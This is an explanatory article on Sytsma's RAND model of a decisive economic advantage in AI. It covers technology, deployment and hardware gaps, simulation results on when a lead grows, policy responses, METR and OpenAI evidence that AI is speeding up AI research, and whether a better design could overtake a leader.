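*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models how copying can work against the forces that widen a lead. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when those forces outweigh copying, so that the gap keeps growing and the follower cannot close it by its own efforts.

The model follows a leading and a following bloc of countries through three gaps. The technology gap, *x*, compares how good their AI and other technology is. The deployment gap, *z*, compares how widely they use AI, and the hardware gap, *h*, compares their chips, data centers and energy supplies. Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. With the self-feedback terms renumbered for simplicity, the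 equations are:

change in *x* per year = *φ* + *λ*₁*x* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* per year = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*₂*z* − *τ* × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)

change in *h* per year = *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*₃*h*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* are the leader's head start. They last between three months and two years and then fade away.

The *λ* terms describe how each gap changes on its own. Copying makes *λ*₁ negative, and a value of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. If better AI helps its owner improve AI faster, *λ*₁ can be positive, and the gap then widens on its own. *λ*₂ and *λ*₃ are always negative in Sytsma's simulations.

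The other terms link the gaps. A bloc learns how to improve AI by using it widely (*β*), and better AI gets used more widely (*ρ*). A shortage of hardware holds back deployment (*τ*). The income gap, *y*, lets the richer bloc buy more hardware (*μ*). When investment responds quickly and costs the same in both blocs, and hardware does not limit deployment, *y* equals *x* + *z*. When investment responds slowly, income takes longer to reflect the other gaps.

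### Two ways to pull ahead without self-improving AI

Even if copying steadily shrinks the technology gap, so that *λ*₁ is negative, the lead can grow in two ways. Where hardware is plentiful, it grows if

*βρ* > *λ*₁*λ*₂

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps.

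Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, so *λ*₁*λ*₂ is 0.04. The leader starts with twice the follower's income, half of it (in logarithms) from technology and half from deployment. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and after 20 years the leader's income is only 10% higher than the follower's. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and after 20 years the leader has about 168 times the follower's income. Copying is equally fast in both cases, but in the second the leader learns faster than its knowledge leaks to the follower.

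Where hardware is scarce, the bloc cannot deploy more AI than its hardware can run, and the lead grows if

*βμ* > *λ*₁(*λ*₃ + *μ*)

Income now buys hardware, the hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology and raises income. Suppose *λ*₁ and *λ*₃ are both −0.2. If *μ* is 0.05, the lead grows only when the learning term *β* is above 0.6. If the leader's extra income pays for hardware twice as fast, so that *μ* is 0.1, *β* only has to be above 0.2. A shortage of chips slows the leader, but it can also protect the leader if the follower can't afford as many.

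In an essay about the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses this to question a common interpretation of DeepSeek's success. In January 2025 the Chinese company's models appeared to match leading American ones at much lower cost, despite American export controls. That narrowed the technology gap, but the United States could still gain an economic lead by using AI more widely and building more data centers. China could gain a lead the same way, even if its models remained somewhat worse.

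### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges and recorded the income gap after 20 years. For the gap to reach a hundredfold by then, the leader would have to grow about 26% a year while the follower did not grow at all.

| Length of head start | Runs that converge, with fast / slow investment | Runs that reach a hundredfold gap, with fast / slow investment |
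|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but hardly affects how many runs converge. This is because in the equations the head start determines how large the gaps are when it ends, while the other terms determine whether they then grow or shrink. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold. Many of these gaps were growing very slowly, since the leader's income in those runs averaged only about 30% more than the follower's after 20 years.

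Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved self-improving AI. In another 80, the gap came from reinvesting income in hardware, and in only two from deployment and learning alone. The median time to reach the gap was about ten years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's essay.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the technology term *λ*₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology reinforced itself in 62.5% of the draws. A range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have lowered that figure to 37.5% and produced far fewer hundredfold gaps.

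The results are more informative when split by the sign of *λ*₁. A positive *λ*₁ practically guarantees that the gap will grow, so all or nearly all of the runs that converged must come from the other 37.5%. This implies that more than half of the runs in which copying shrinks the technology gap converged, and that only about 5% of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 78% of the runs with self-improving AI. The model therefore gives little reason to expect extreme dominance unless AI strongly speeds up its own improvement for the leader alone.

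Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.50 from several guesses. Recent improvements in AI software have had the same effect as doubling the available computing power every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of the progress would count towards the technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain after rivals had copied the rest. If the leader kept only a tenth, the same calculation would give about 0.2.

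The ranges for *β* and *ρ* are even less certain. Sytsma lets each range from 0 to 1 because no evidence narrows them down. As a result, about 86% of the draws without self-improving AI would meet the condition for deployment and learning to widen the lead if hardware never ran short. Hardware usually did run short as deployment grew, so this route produced a hundredfold gap only twice.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. The stronger policy package, called full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and hardware investment. In its strongest form, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI but only 12% of the cases with it. Measures to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries prevented that gap in only 19% and 1% of these cases, respectively.

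Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support this better for self-improving AI than for the other cases. Without self-improving AI, the weakest version of full-stack denial prevented 30% of hundredfold gaps, while the strongest prevented 93%. The strongest version also worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

The model leaves out some of the factors Davidson considered most important. Its blocs produce a single kind of good and do not trade with each other, so neither can withhold a vital machine or profit from selling AI to the other, and no third country can take sides. The model assumes that the strength of copying stays the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers copied more as they fell further behind, a gap that grows forever in the model might instead level off at a large size. The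 model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and reliably does what its owners want.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Whether technology reinforces itself is the most important question in the simulations, and there is now some evidence on part of it. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration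 over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Removing it was an attempt to slow the spread of knowledge, and suggests that Anthropic thinks rivals could use what it has learned.

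OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. An earlier report of the same name, from September, warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks done one after another. If agents did 46% of them instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go less than twice as fast.

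These findings make it plausible that better AI speeds up further progress, but a positive *λ*₁ also requires the leader to gain more than its rivals. Suppose A is six months ahead of B, measured in progress at the old pace. If only A doubles its speed, its lead grows to 18 months' worth of progress after a year. If both double their speed, the lead stays at six months' worth, which B can now cover in three months.

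METR studied one company, and OpenAI reported on its own work, so neither can show whether one company is pulling away or all of them are speeding up. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes models from all developers. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offers other explanations, such as Anthropic's models being less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Competition between AI firms has so far looked more like everyone speeding up, though a company that kept its best model to itself could change that.

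### Could a better design still win?

Davidson and Sytsma both track the size of a lead. Neither compares two designs, such as a robot that is easier to build or a chip that needs less power, but their equations can show the lead a better design would have to overcome.

Suppose B starts with half of A's output but has a better robot, which makes its economy grow faster at any given size. Under steady growth, any such advantage eventually lets B overtake A. If B grows by 15% a year and A by 10%, this takes about 16 years. Under Davidson's formula, B's growth also depends on its size, so B overtakes A only if its *k* is more than twice A's. If A's *k* is 0.05 and B's is 0.11, B catches up after eight years and four months. If B's is 0.075, B keeps falling further behind, although its design is 50% better.

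Arriving late makes this much harder. In the earlier example, A's output was six times B's by year eight. If B discovered its better robot only then, its *k* would have to be more than six times A's. Accelerating growth therefore raises the standard a better design has to meet, and the standard rises faster the longer the design takes to arrive.

Sytsma's equations can produce a similar result when B has better technology but A uses AI more widely. Suppose *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, both gaps shrink by 20% a year on their own, and hardware is plentiful. If B's technology is 22% better and A's deployment is 65% greater, A catches up in technology after about 17 months and then pulls ahead, because part of B's advantage leaks to A and A learns more from having more AI in use. B would win if its lead in technology were larger than A's lead in deployment. If *β* and *ρ* are only 0.1, both gaps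 gradually disappear.

When A catches up in this way, it beats B because of its head start, but users still end up with technology at least as good as B's. If A caught up by copying B's robot, the better design has won, but a single number for technology isn't enough to determine whether A did so.

Fast production could also help A switch to B's design sooner. If A can double its number of robots in a month, it could replace all of its old ones with B's design in about a month once it had retooled its factories. Ford needed about a year to retool for the Model A, but robots that can build whole factories might need much less. A would still have to learn of the design, get the right to use it or take it without permission, and be willing to give up its own.
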